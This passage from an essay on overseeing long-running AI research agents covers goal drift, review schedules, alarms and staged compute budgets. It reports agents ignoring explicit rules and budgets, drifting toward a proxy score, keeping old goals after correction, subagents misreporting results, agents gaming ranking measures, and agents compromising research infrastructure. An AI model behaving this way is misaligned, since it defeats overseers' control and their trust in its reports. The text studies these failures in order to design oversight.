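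To find the cause, the group replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions could not explain much of the drift. When the group kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their earlier behavior, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also can't trade properly, so the test may partly have measured confusion.

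Newer models do much better in the basic test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, though all had the emphatic instructions. The models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some recognized the right goal but failed to return to it fully. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept many of the wrong ones.

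A research agent that takes over a project that has drifted from its goal might behave similarly. It could start new experiments on duplicates but leave the filter experiments running, because nobody told it to stop them. But the risk depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues repeated the test in a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients, most models recovered well. In both settings, the agents also had only two goals to choose between, whereas a research agent could depart from its goal in many more ways.

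Coding agents also drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies accumulated context as one likely factor, along with pressure from the environment and how well a constraint fits the model's own values. In research, the pressure may come from a good result. The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week program kept returning to variations on its latest success, though no one had argued for them.

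### Two unpublished questions, six days each

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of agents losing track of a research brief. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The papers' own authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

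One question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality traits as directions in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for computing. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and request a more readable draft.

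The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The agents had handled all the engineering, including literature searches and hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests and never returned to them.

They also disregarded several explicit instructions and limits.

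| What the agents were supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spend a minimum time exploring before committing to an approach | One planned 42 hours and settled on a method after 5; the other committed to its main finding 40 hours early |
| Use a paid credit for the best available AI reviewer | Only one of the two did |
| Keep the paper to nine pages | Both papers ran onto a tenth |
| Use the remaining budget to improve the work | One spent just over a third of its $3,000, the other about 40% |

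Kirgis and colleagues added the exploration rule because agents in pilot runs had committed too early. A gate kept the agent from starting to write the paper for 48 hours. A second agent could override the gate if it judged the exploration sufficient, so the rule still depended on the kind of judgment it was meant to replace.

In their section on instruction drift, Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on and then ignored them. They suspect that the agents managed their context poorly and lost instructions during compaction. This could plausibly explain why agents broke the page limit, which mattered only at the end, although an agent that keeps adding caveats may overrun a limit it still remembers. Early success is a better explanation than forgetting for an agent that stopped exploring after five hours, since it had planned to test three methods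 and dropped the other two after getting some positive results from the first.

In the detector run, the subgoal of producing a paper seems to have replaced the goal of answering the question. After its first attempts failed, the agent wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that none could work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had required a paper and given the agent no way to abstain. Writing one was the only part of the assignment the agent could still complete.

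No significant reward hacking was found. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, although some collaborators felt that settling so early on a negative result came close to reward hacking. A monitor for cheating would probably have missed most of what went wrong, because the agents reported their work honestly.

The evidence comes from only five runs (two pilots, the two main runs and one repetition). In the repetition, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the detector question in OpenAI's own agent software. It again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new, but it mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the first attempt by finding a data set with a real shift instead of relying almost entirely on artificial shifts.

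The reviewers may have been biased, because they were co-authors of the study, had answered the same questions themselves, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished papers, raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. The logs also show that the agents broke rules, so that finding doesn't depend on the reviewers' grades.

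### Which remedies help

Putting the original brief back into the context after every summary keeps agents from relying on copies of copies. If every agent reads the brief itself and understands 98% of it, the fiftieth also understands 98%, because the losses don't compound. Software should do this automatically, since the model still dropped constraints when Salle and colleagues asked it to preserve them, and Liu found that more careful instructions to the note writer changed little. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Codex CLI already reinserts the initial context, and another agent uses an extra turn to check whether its summary has lost anything critical. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting the user's constraints and storing them separately from the summary, which would also preserve rules that people add later.

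Rereading its instructions is not enough if an agent misjudges what it reads. In the repetition by Kirgis and colleagues, the software supplied the instructions on every turn, but the agent still ran weak experiments and misformatted its paper. Both the model and the software had changed since the original run, so the repetition doesn't isolate the effect of rereading.

A fresh context removes the pattern of earlier actions, which seems to matter more than the distance from the instructions. What the new agent receives also matters. Liu found that a complete record works well for a new agent, while Menon and colleagues found that a new agent can inherit drift from its predecessor's history. These results are compatible, because Liu's agents had no wrong goal to inherit and their record left out the earlier agents' reasoning. They suggest giving the new agent the original brief and the measured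 results, but not the old agent's plans or its account of what to do next, though this combination still needs testing.

Losing context made no visible difference in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A software bug erased the detector agent's context 14 times and the personality agent's five times, yet both failed in similar ways. After each reset, the software directed the agent back to its project files. If those files already describe the project as a paper about why no detector can work, the agent will start again from that conclusion.

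Some indirect evidence supports restating the goal before each phase. Emphatic instructions greatly reduced drift in the older models. In the newer ones, stating that the budget included stocks the agent already held made a large difference for GPT-5 mini, but little for most of the others. Neither experiment repeated the goal partway through. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 steps so that it had to pursue the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

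A team that edits the brief after a direction review therefore can't assume that the agent has changed course. The Arcadia agents returned to their old score after every correction, although in their case nobody had withdrawn that score. The new instruction should name the work that must end, for example: "Stop all experiments on the short-page filter, cancel those in the queue, and spend the remaining 600 GPU-hours on duplicates." The team can then check the queue the next morning to see whether the agent has complied.

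An independent comparison of the work with the brief could catch drift that the agent doesn't notice. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to watch others and steer them back toward the overall goal. But agents may not fix the problems a reviewer detects. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewer identified most of the serious faults, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviewer also listed major and minor faults side by side, and judged each draft as a conference paper rather than as an answer to the brief.

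Checks worked better when they concerned a specific fact. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. A comparison with the brief could be just as specific, such as checking whether the agent has tested all three methods it planned to test. The result should go to a person, or to software that can block the next phase, because the agent may ignore it if free to do so. This gate is also better than a minimum time, because an agent could spend that time waiting.

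### Telling drift from a justified change of course

Asking the agent about its goal is an easy first test, and a wrong answer is a clear warning. Arike and colleagues found that agents with higher drift scores more often stated the wrong goal when asked. However, some of the newer models named the right goal and still failed to act on it, so a right answer is little evidence that an agent is pursuing its goal. A backbrief has the same weakness, since it shows what the agent intends before it has had any success to build on.

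How the agent uses its computing time is more informative. A supervisor can assign each experiment to the sentence of the brief it serves and add up the time. If the share devoted to duplicates falls from 90% in the first week to 30% in the sixth, she should be able to find a decision in the log that explains the fall. A justified change usually follows a particular result, while drift tends to build up over many small steps, none of which looks like a decision. The agent can make the two easier to tell apart by recording the old aim, the new one, the result that prompted the change and what would reverse it.

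She can also adapt Arike and colleagues' comparison of an agent under pressure with one left alone. Several new agents receive the brief and the results so far, but not the working agent's plans, and each divides the next 100 GPU-hours among possible experiments. Suppose the new agents give duplicates 80 hours on average and the working agent gives them 30. The difference is 50 of the 100 hours, or 0.5 on the drift score's scale.

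A large difference doesn't prove drift, because the working agent may know something the new agents don't. The supervisor can ask for its evidence and show it to them. If they cut their own allocation after learning that the supplier already removes near-duplicates, the change was probably justified, and she should revise the brief. If the only evidence is that the filter keeps raising the score, they will probably keep their allocation, and she should send the agent back to its question. Copies of the same model may share a mistake, so she has to judge the evidence herself when the decision is expensive.

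This judgment also depends on whether the evidence is strong enough for the size of the change. The detector agent's failed attempts gave it a reason to change its question. But it had tried only a handful of signals, mostly on artificial data. That might justify trying a different kind of signal, but not declaring the problem impossible. The personality agent had even less reason to drop two of its three methods, since it had no results from either.

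## How often to review direction

A supervisor can correct a drifting agent only when she looks at its work. If she reviews its direction once a month, a wrong turn on the second day can waste four weeks. If she looks every hour, she is doing output review again. The best interval depends on how much effort a review takes, how often the program goes wrong and how much work each mistake wastes while it lasts.

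### A rule for fixed intervals

Suppose a review takes *c* person-days and wrong turns arise at a rate of λ a day. A wrong turn might be goal drift, a flawed comparison or a line of work that no longer matters. Each one wastes the equivalent of *w* person-days of work a day until the next review ends it.

If reviews are *T* days apart, they cost *c*/*T* a day. A wrong turn is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts *T*/2 days and wastes *wT*/2. Multiplying by λ gives the waste per day, so the total is

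cost per day = *c*/*T* + λ*wT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*w*/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

*T*\* = √(2*c* / (λ*w*)).

For example, if a review takes 2 person-days, a wrong turn arises every ten days on average (λ = 0.1), and each wrong turn wastes 4 person-days a day until a review catches it, the best interval between reviews is about 3.2 days. The team then spends about 0.63 person-days a day on reviews and loses the same amount to wrong turns.

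These numbers are invented, and a real team would have to estimate its own, but a rough guess is good enough. A team that misjudges the rate of wrong turns by a factor of four would choose an interval twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25%. In the example, a weekly review would cost a third more than the best schedule.

The rule assumes that wrong turns are rare, that reviews find them, and that the only harm is wasted work. In the example, wrong turns are rare enough, since the chance of two or more in one interval is about 4%. The assumption that reviews find them is less safe. If a review catches a given wrong turn only half the time, the wrong turn lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval, and the best interval falls to about 1.8 days. This figure also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the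 wrong turn. If the agent's summary omits the faulty step every time, reading summaries more often won't help.

Reviews can also stop work that would have succeeded. If each review has a 5% chance of doing so, and each such mistake loses 40 person-days, a review uses up 4 person-days on average instead of 2, and the best interval between reviews rises to about 4.5 days.

Engineers were studying this problem by 1970, when Thomas Sheridan published a procedure for deciding how long a process supervisor should wait between samples if she resets the controls after each one. Before taking a sample, she works out what she would do after each possible result, and how much better that would be on average than relying on old information. She then weighs this improvement against the cost of sampling.

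People don't seem to do this well by instinct. In an experiment described in *Supervisory sampling and control*, people predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of their predictions, much as the rule above combines review time with waste. They made several consistent errors compared with the optimal strategy. The task was much simpler than research, but the result is a reason to calculate how often to review before settling on a weekly meeting out of habit.

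### What happens when agents speed up

If the agents in the example become ten times faster, they make ten times as many decisions a day. Wrong turns then arise ten times as often, and each wastes ten times as much work a day. The product λ*w* rises a hundredfold, so the best interval falls from 3.2 days to 0.32. Each review still covers the same amount of work and takes 2 person-days, so the team now needs about 6.3 person-days of review a day instead of 0.63.

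Review time has risen as fast as the agents' output. Direction review is coarser than output review and takes much less time at first, but that time still grows with the volume of output. A team of three that adopted direction review to keep up with its agents would need more than six people for reviews alone.

| Situation | Best interval | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 3.2 days | 0.63 person-days |
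| Ten times faster | 0.32 days | 6.3 person-days |
| Faster, and each review costs a quarter as much | 0.16 days | 3.2 person-days |
| Faster, with a tenth as many errors per unit of work | 1 day | 2 person-days |
| Faster, and wasted work is worth a tenth as much | 1 day | 2 person-days |
| Faster, with all three improvements | 1.6 days | 0.32 person-days |

No single improvement in the table makes up for the increase in speed, because each affects review time only through its square root. Shortening reviews would be enough on its own only if they became a hundred times shorter. The supervisor would then read a ten-minute report every quarter of an hour, which is a poor way to think about direction. Together, the three improvements bring review time below its original level.

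A team can also keep the old interval of 3.2 days and accept more waste. Suppose a wrong turn derails the whole program until the next review. The original program would be on course about 86% of the time, and the faster one only about 30%. But the faster program does ten times as much work, so it would still produce about three and a half times as much useful work for the same review time. This makes sense when computing is cheap, supervisors are scarce and a fresh test at the end can separate good results from bad ones. It makes much less sense if the results produced off course look just as convincing as the good ones.

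A program can also grow by running ten times as many agents at the original speed. If each wrong turn affects only one agent, λ rises tenfold but *w* stays the same. If one review of all the agents takes 2 person-days, the best interval is a day and review time rises only to 2 person-days a day. That assumption is optimistic, since reviewing ten agents probably takes longer than reviewing one.

### Harm that a later review can't undo

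The rule assumes that a wrong turn does damage gradually until the next review stops it, but some mistakes do all their damage at once. An agent might delete the only copy of a data set, publish private information or send a dangerous design to an outside laboratory. Reviewers can work out what happened the next morning, but they can't reverse it.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of an accident that causes a loss of 10,000 person-days. The expected loss is 10 person-days a day, about 16 times what the team in the example spends on reviews. If the harm is immediate, the loss is the same whether reviews are an hour or a month apart, so it does not affect *T*\*. A team that relied on the formula would review every 3.2 days and do nothing to reduce its largest risk.

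Shorter review intervals help prevent harm only when the harm takes time to develop. If a faulty model will reach customers in five days, a review every three days has a chance of stopping it, while a review every two weeks may come too late. Preventing immediate harm requires approval before an action or software that blocks it. The supervisor can then set the review interval for the rest of the work, where a mistake wastes only time and computing.

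### Fixed dates and alarms

She could also wait for something to happen before holding a review. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named the two approaches "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, the U.S. Congress examines government agencies on its own initiative. With fire alarms, it relies on procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain when an agency departs from what Congress wanted. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, summarize the argument that alarms are less work for Congress than patrols, and that the prospect of a complaint may deter officials from departing from its wishes. Congress can therefore look inattentive without giving up control.

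The evidence from political science is mixed on whether this is enough. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute among scholars. Some think experts will mislead the politicians who rely on them, so that delegation amounts to abdication, while others trust oversight to prevent this. Relying on alarms may also lead to fewer patrols. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* reports Elaine Kamarck's finding that Congress still reacts to scandals but has become less willing to look for problems in advance.

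For a research program, an alarm could be a rule that triggers a review when the agent has used half its budget, run ten experiments without progress or changed a comparison. Suppose alarms catch three-quarters of the wrong turns in the original example as soon as they arise. Scheduled reviews then need to find only the remaining quarter, so the best interval doubles to 6.3 days and the total time lost to reviews and wrong turns falls by 0.63 person-days a day. If each alarm takes half a person-day to investigate, the alarms save time overall with up to about 16 false alarms for every real one.

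A supervisor would probably stop taking alarms seriously long before that. Cameron and Gordon describe the same problem in the U.S. courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court to a ruling that departs from its doctrine. In one model, a judge with extreme views dissents so often over marginal cases that the Court learns to ignore the dissents. Anthropic's monitoring has a similar problem of scale, since people see only a tiny share of the transcripts it flags.

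It matters a great deal who raises the alarm.

| Who raises it | What they can catch | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| The working agent | Failed plans, surprises, gaps in the brief | It won't report a choice that it considers correct |
| Another AI agent | Departures from the brief | It may share the first agent's mistakes or report trivial ones |
| A fixed software rule | Spending, repeated experiments, forbidden commands | It can't judge whether an experiment serves the purpose |
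| People who use the results | Results that fail in practice | They find out late and may notice only what affects them |

Complaints are also biased toward bad news. Cameron and Gordon compare clients of a government agency to students, who complain to a professor when a teaching assistant grades them too harshly but never when the grade is too generous. Similarly, a research agent is more likely to ask for help when an experiment fails than when it succeeds too easily. In the near-duplicates project, the unfair comparison produced a gain of 1.4 points, which gave nobody a reason to complain. An alarm for unexpectedly good results would have caught this, but only with a threshold below 1.4 points.

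An alarm should also be easy to verify. Cameron and Gordon conclude that alarms raised by a politician's challengers can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the politician can dismiss them as fake, and voters will often disregard them. An alarm such as "the agent spent 70% of this week's GPU-hours on the short-page filter", with the log attached, can be checked in a minute, whereas people could argue over "the agent may have drifted".

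The agent should therefore be able to raise an alarm but not to change the thresholds or edit the log they rely on. People can write alarms only for mistakes they expect, so scheduled reviews remain the main way to find the others. A team that adds alarms should hold these reviews less often, but not stop them.

### Long and short funding cycles

Research funders have faced a version of this choice for decades. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organization, appointed researchers for five years at a time, let them change projects and usually renewed them at least once. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, paid for specific projects with defined deliverables, typically on a three-year cycle, and was less forgiving of failure.

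The comparison covered 69 HHMI investigators and 348 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the first group. According to the preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that ranked below their own least-cited work from before the appointment, as one would expect if they were taking greater risks.

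The gains appeared only four to five years after the appointment. For the first three years, the two groups' output was about the same, so a reviewer who compared them then would have seen no benefit from the extra freedom. Reviewing more often than a good idea takes to show results mostly creates more occasions to stop it, without finding wrong turns any sooner.

HHMI seems to have allowed for this in its first review. About 15.5% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, compared with 28.3% of the remaining investigators at the second. A better publication record significantly improved the odds of renewal only at the second review. The investigators said that reviewers at the first mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain payoffs.

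Azoulay and colleagues also describe Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques. Experts can misjudge a direction, as they did here, but presumably many other scientists ignored similar advice and found nothing.

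However, the study can't show that the longer interval caused the difference. HHMI scientists also received better feedback, more freedom and more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar. HHMI's selection panel may also have chosen people who were about to do something new. According to the blog Nintil, HHMI scientists already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointment. By the end of their careers the ratio was about 2.7, though this unadjusted figure includes the earlier papers. Nintil also disputes that NIH grants run on a three-year cycle, since fewer than a tenth of the NIH's standard grants last three years or less. The difference in review intervals may therefore have been smaller than it sounds.

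ARPA-E, a U.S. agency for high-risk energy research, does almost the opposite of HHMI. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency is substantially involved in the projects it funds and reviews them every quarter. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes its staff as holding real options, or rights to change an investment as they learn more, which let them abandon a project or shrink or extend its budget or timeline. According to Physics Today, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. Goldstein and Kearney's study describes how a funder manages risk, but does not test quarterly reviews against less frequent ones. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) considered active management important to the agency, but added that such features neither guarantee success nor are necessary for it.

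HHMI and ARPA-E may both review at the right frequency for the research they fund. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies. A quarterly test can show whether a battery is getting closer to a required capacity, but a biologist looking for an unknown mechanism can learn very little from three months without a result. Frequent reviews are therefore more likely to find a wrong turn at ARPA-E than at HHMI, and less likely to stop good work by mistake.

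Shorter review cycles make more sense for research agents than for either group of scientists. A laboratory that loses its funding also loses its staff, which is partly why HHMI pays for a two-year phase-out. A team can stop an agent and restart it from its files a few days later, so a mistaken stop is easier to reverse. The team can also release computing power in stages and decide only on the next portion at each review.

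Nintil cites a mathematical model in which it is best to start many projects and quickly end those that show no promise, but objects that scientists will stop proposing slow, ambitious projects if they expect those projects to be ended early. This objection is weaker for agents, because people can write ambitious directions into the brief. But an agent told that it needs a positive result by Wednesday may still choose whatever will produce one by then.

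Calendar time is also a poor unit for applying these findings to research agents. HHMI investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, and their renewal application contained only five. The agents in ResearchArena needed about eight hours per paper, so one agent would produce 29 in less than ten days. A rule such as "five years" therefore means little without the pace of the work, though this comparison doesn't show that ten days is the right interval for agents.

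### An AI supervisor that enforces persistence

The most direct evidence on reviews for research agents comes from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). In it, Du and Chung study Station, a simulated research community in which six agents from three developers choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A run lasts 300 ticks without human intervention. In each tick, every agent receives an update and responds once.

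One agent becomes the Supervisor and stops doing research. Every other established agent submits a proposal and commits to its direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor meets each agent every 10 ticks, or every 20 for the longest-serving ones. It rejects almost every request to change direction early, making exceptions only when the work is impossible, for example because an essential software package is missing. Its instructions forbid it from suggesting research directions of its own.

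Station also has a check called Meta Reflection. Every 50 ticks, GPT-5.5 temporarily replaces the agent's usual model and reviews the agent's work in the role of an outside human expert. It may ask whether the agent is switching too quickly or is stuck on small variations.

Du and Chung gave the agents the central questions of three recent conference papers, but not the findings, and counted how many of each paper's roughly ten to twelve findings the agents rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7% on average. With comparable experiment time, two systems that coordinate research centrally recovered far fewer, with 15.4% for Codex Multiagent-v2 and 14.4% to 20.6% for AI Scientist-v2. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, but a finding counted only if the agents had experimental evidence for it.

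Station keeps most of its advantage without supervision. Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together and repeated one task, on whether a game-playing AI system forms internal plans. Recovery fell substantially, from 75.8% to 57.9%, but was still three times the best competing result of 19.2%. The average time an agent spent on one direction fell from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. The test had only three runs per version and can't separate the effects of the two mechanisms. It also didn't vary the interval between reviews, so nobody knows whether 60 ticks is better than 30 or 100.

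The largest losses were in findings that required agents to build on earlier findings. This fits the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents abandoned reasonable first ideas after small, weak tests. The same rule could make matters worse for an agent like Safdar and Saadeldin's, which kept varying its latest success for weeks.

Meta Reflection may have helped with that opposite problem. In one case, an agent had been studying how the game-playing system represents walls, which had little to do with planning. After a reflection, it applied the same method to movable boxes, which were relevant to planning. In 71.7% of 92 cases, a reflection came before experiments that deepened or tested the existing direction. There is no comparable figure for other moments, so this doesn't show that the reflections caused those experiments.

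Committing an agent to a direction is useful only if the direction is good. One author of the original planning paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5. The Supervisor generally approves proposals and then enforces them, so it would have kept agents on most of these for 60 ticks. A person's review would help most before the commitment begins. Five agents with 60-tick commitments would submit about 25 proposals in a run, which a person could read in roughly four hours at ten minutes each.

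Station's results also suggest when to hold a later review. It had recovered 61.2% of the findings after 100 ticks, and the last two-thirds of the run added only 1.5 points, well within the uncertainty. The score doesn't count anything useful that the original papers didn't contain, and a real program has no list of correct answers to check against. Still, a person reviewing the run at tick 100 could have asked why agents were neglecting the harder follow-up questions.

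### Choosing a schedule

Station separates how often someone looks from how often the direction may change. Human funders do this too, sometimes in the opposite way.

| Program | How often someone looks | When the direction can change |
|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | Annual meetings with other scientists | Any time the scientist decides, with renewal after five years |
| ARPA-E projects | Quarterly reviews | Any time, including an early end |
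| Station | Every 10 or 20 ticks | After 60 ticks, with rare exceptions |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week program | Daily checks for breakdowns | Whenever people intervened, about every nine days |

Few schedules have been published for reviewing the direction of long-running agent programs, and the leading laboratories don't appear to have said how often they do it. OpenAI's figures on human intervention show whether people stepped in during a task, not when they reviewed a whole program. A team therefore has to choose its own interval and adjust it. If reviewers find nothing to correct in five consecutive reviews, the team can try a longer interval, provided it has checked that they would have noticed a mistake.

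In the near-duplicates project, a review takes an hour, or an eighth of a person-day. The agent runs about ten experiments a day, so if it takes one wrong turn in forty experiments, λ is 0.25 a day. If each wrong turn wastes the equivalent of one person-day of work each day, the best interval between reviews is one day. Over the week, the researcher would spend four or five hours on reviews and half a day on the brief, which is far less than the forty hours of output review.

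The reviews shouldn't all be the same, because the choices that affect every later experiment, such as how to prepare the data and what to compare, come at the beginning. If wrong turns are four times as common on the first day as later in the week, the rule halves the interval for that day. The researcher could therefore hold the first review after half a day, or about five experiments, and use it to read the scripts. The fifty-word rule is there, and it probably wouldn't appear in a daily summary. At that stage, she should ask whether the comparison is fair and whether the question is still the right one, as HHMI's first reviewers asked about new projects. She can check whether the score has risen later, when there have been enough experiments to tell.

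## Compute and money as means of steering

A planned review takes place only if the agent waits for it. In the near-duplicates project, the researcher wants to read the scripts after about five experiments, but if she is in meetings then, the agent will start the sixth. She can prevent this by releasing the compute budget in stages. The project has 2,000 GPU-hours for forty experiments, or about 50 each, so she releases 250 at first and the rest once she has read the scripts. The cluster's job scheduler then won't start a sixth experiment until she releases the remaining hours.

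Unlike most ways of steering, a budget takes effect without anyone reading the work. An agent may misunderstand an instruction such as "make a fair comparison", and a person has to read its scripts to find out. A limit on GPU-hours applies whatever the agent is doing, and people can enforce it outside the agent, in software the agent can't change. OpenAI imposed a similar outside control on July 20, 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

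The limit has to cover everything the agent can spend. If it covers only GPU-hours on the team's cluster, an agent with access to a company account could rent chips elsewhere or pay for a commercial model to do the work.

### Ceilings, splits and stages

The simplest use of a budget is to set a ceiling on one program's spending, which limits how much the team can lose. The ceiling should depend on how much the answer to the program's question is worth. Suppose cleaning the data would save 10,000 GPU-hours on the next large model if it works and waste 10,000 if it doesn't, and the team considers both equally likely. Cleaning without a study has an expected gain of zero. A perfectly reliable study would let the team clean only when it helps, which raises the expected gain to 5,000 GPU-hours, so the team should never spend more than that on the study. But a ceiling doesn't make an agent thorough.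 The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their money unspent.

A budget can also divide resources between lines of research. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described ranking about 300 internal projects to decide which get computing power. Spending half an hour on each project would take one person almost four working weeks, so whoever ranks them can't know much about each one. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to several people close to the company, executives often turned down researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too few credits to validate their research. Chen rejected the wider claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term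 research, and said such research still received most of the company's computing power.

Giving a project too little can be worse than giving it nothing. The near-duplicates agent measured a gain of 0.6 points, give or take 0.3, and the team had decided to clean its data if the whole interval lay above 0.2. With half the budget, the agent could have run only half as many repeats, and the uncertainty would have grown by a factor of √2 to about 0.42. The interval would then have started at 0.18, below the threshold, and the team would have used 1,000 GPU-hours without reaching a decision.

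The researcher's 250 GPU-hours are an example of staged release, in which each portion depends on a milestone or a review. OpenAI controls access to its models in stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release. Stages limit how much a project can waste on a wrong turn, but only if the person who releases the next portion checks the work first.

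### Successive halving

A team can turn splitting and staging into a rule that needs no further human decisions. Successive halving gives every option an equal share of a first portion, drops the worse half, divides the next portion among the rest, and repeats this until one is left. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, credit the rule to Karnin and colleagues (2013) and apply it to choosing the training settings of machine-learning models. If *B* is the total budget, *n* the number of options at the start and *S* the number still running, each surviving option receives

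*B* / (*S* · log₂ *n*)

in the next round, with both the logarithm rounded up and the result rounded down if necessary.

Suppose 16 lines of research share 64 GPU-days. Since log₂ 16 is 4, there are four rounds of 16 GPU-days each. The last two columns of the table add two invented lines, one that improves quickly and one slowly.

| Round | Lines running | GPU-days for each | Total per surviving line | Gain of the fast line | Gain of the slow line, if it continued |
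|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |

The rule's main attraction is that the winner receives 15 GPU-days, almost four times its share under an equal split. *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2021) explains that dropping the least promising options frees exponentially more computing for the best ones. But the slow line, which would have won by a full point, is probably dropped in the first round, when half of the lines are eliminated after one GPU-day each.

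People only list the 16 lines, set the budget and choose a measure, which then determines all 15 eliminations. A line that would improve answers about computer code has no chance if the measure covers only general questions. Agents that know the measure can also game it, and they have to do so early to avoid elimination. The ranking is relative, so even if all 16 lines are worthless, one still wins and receives 15 GPU-days. Requiring a minimum gain in each round would prevent this.

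Chance matters most in the first round, when each line has had the least compute. If 15 lines are equally good and the sixteenth is better by one standard deviation of the measurement error, the sixteenth still has about a 17% chance of finishing in the bottom half and being eliminated in round 1.

A much larger budget would protect the slow line. The team would need 448 GPU-days in total to give all 16 lines 7 GPU-days each before the first cut. Jamieson and Talwalkar suggest doubling the budget repeatedly when nobody knows how much is enough, and calculate that this uses at most twice the necessary amount. In research, however, the team may not recognize when it has spent enough, because a slow line that has already been dropped looks just like a bad one.

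Starting fewer lines helps more. With four lines and the same 64 GPU-days, each line receives 8 before the first cut, and by then the slow line is already ahead. However, twelve ideas never get a trial. The team could also start all sixteen lines and hold back a quarter of the budget. This would reduce the first round from 24 GPU-hours per line to 18, but a person could later give 8 more GPU-days to each of two lines dropped under the rule. That person would need to choose them for a reason other than their score, such as a mechanism that should take longer to work.

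Successive halving therefore suits options that differ only in their settings and improve in similar ways, but it works poorly for research lines that need different amounts of time. For example, an early ranking would have missed the benefits of HHMI's long appointments.

### Investors and state-owned firms

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, also pay in stages and decide before each one whether to continue. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors monitored companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research and development, and high market values relative to book value. A research company may leave nothing of value if it fails, and its founders know far more about its prospects than the investors do.

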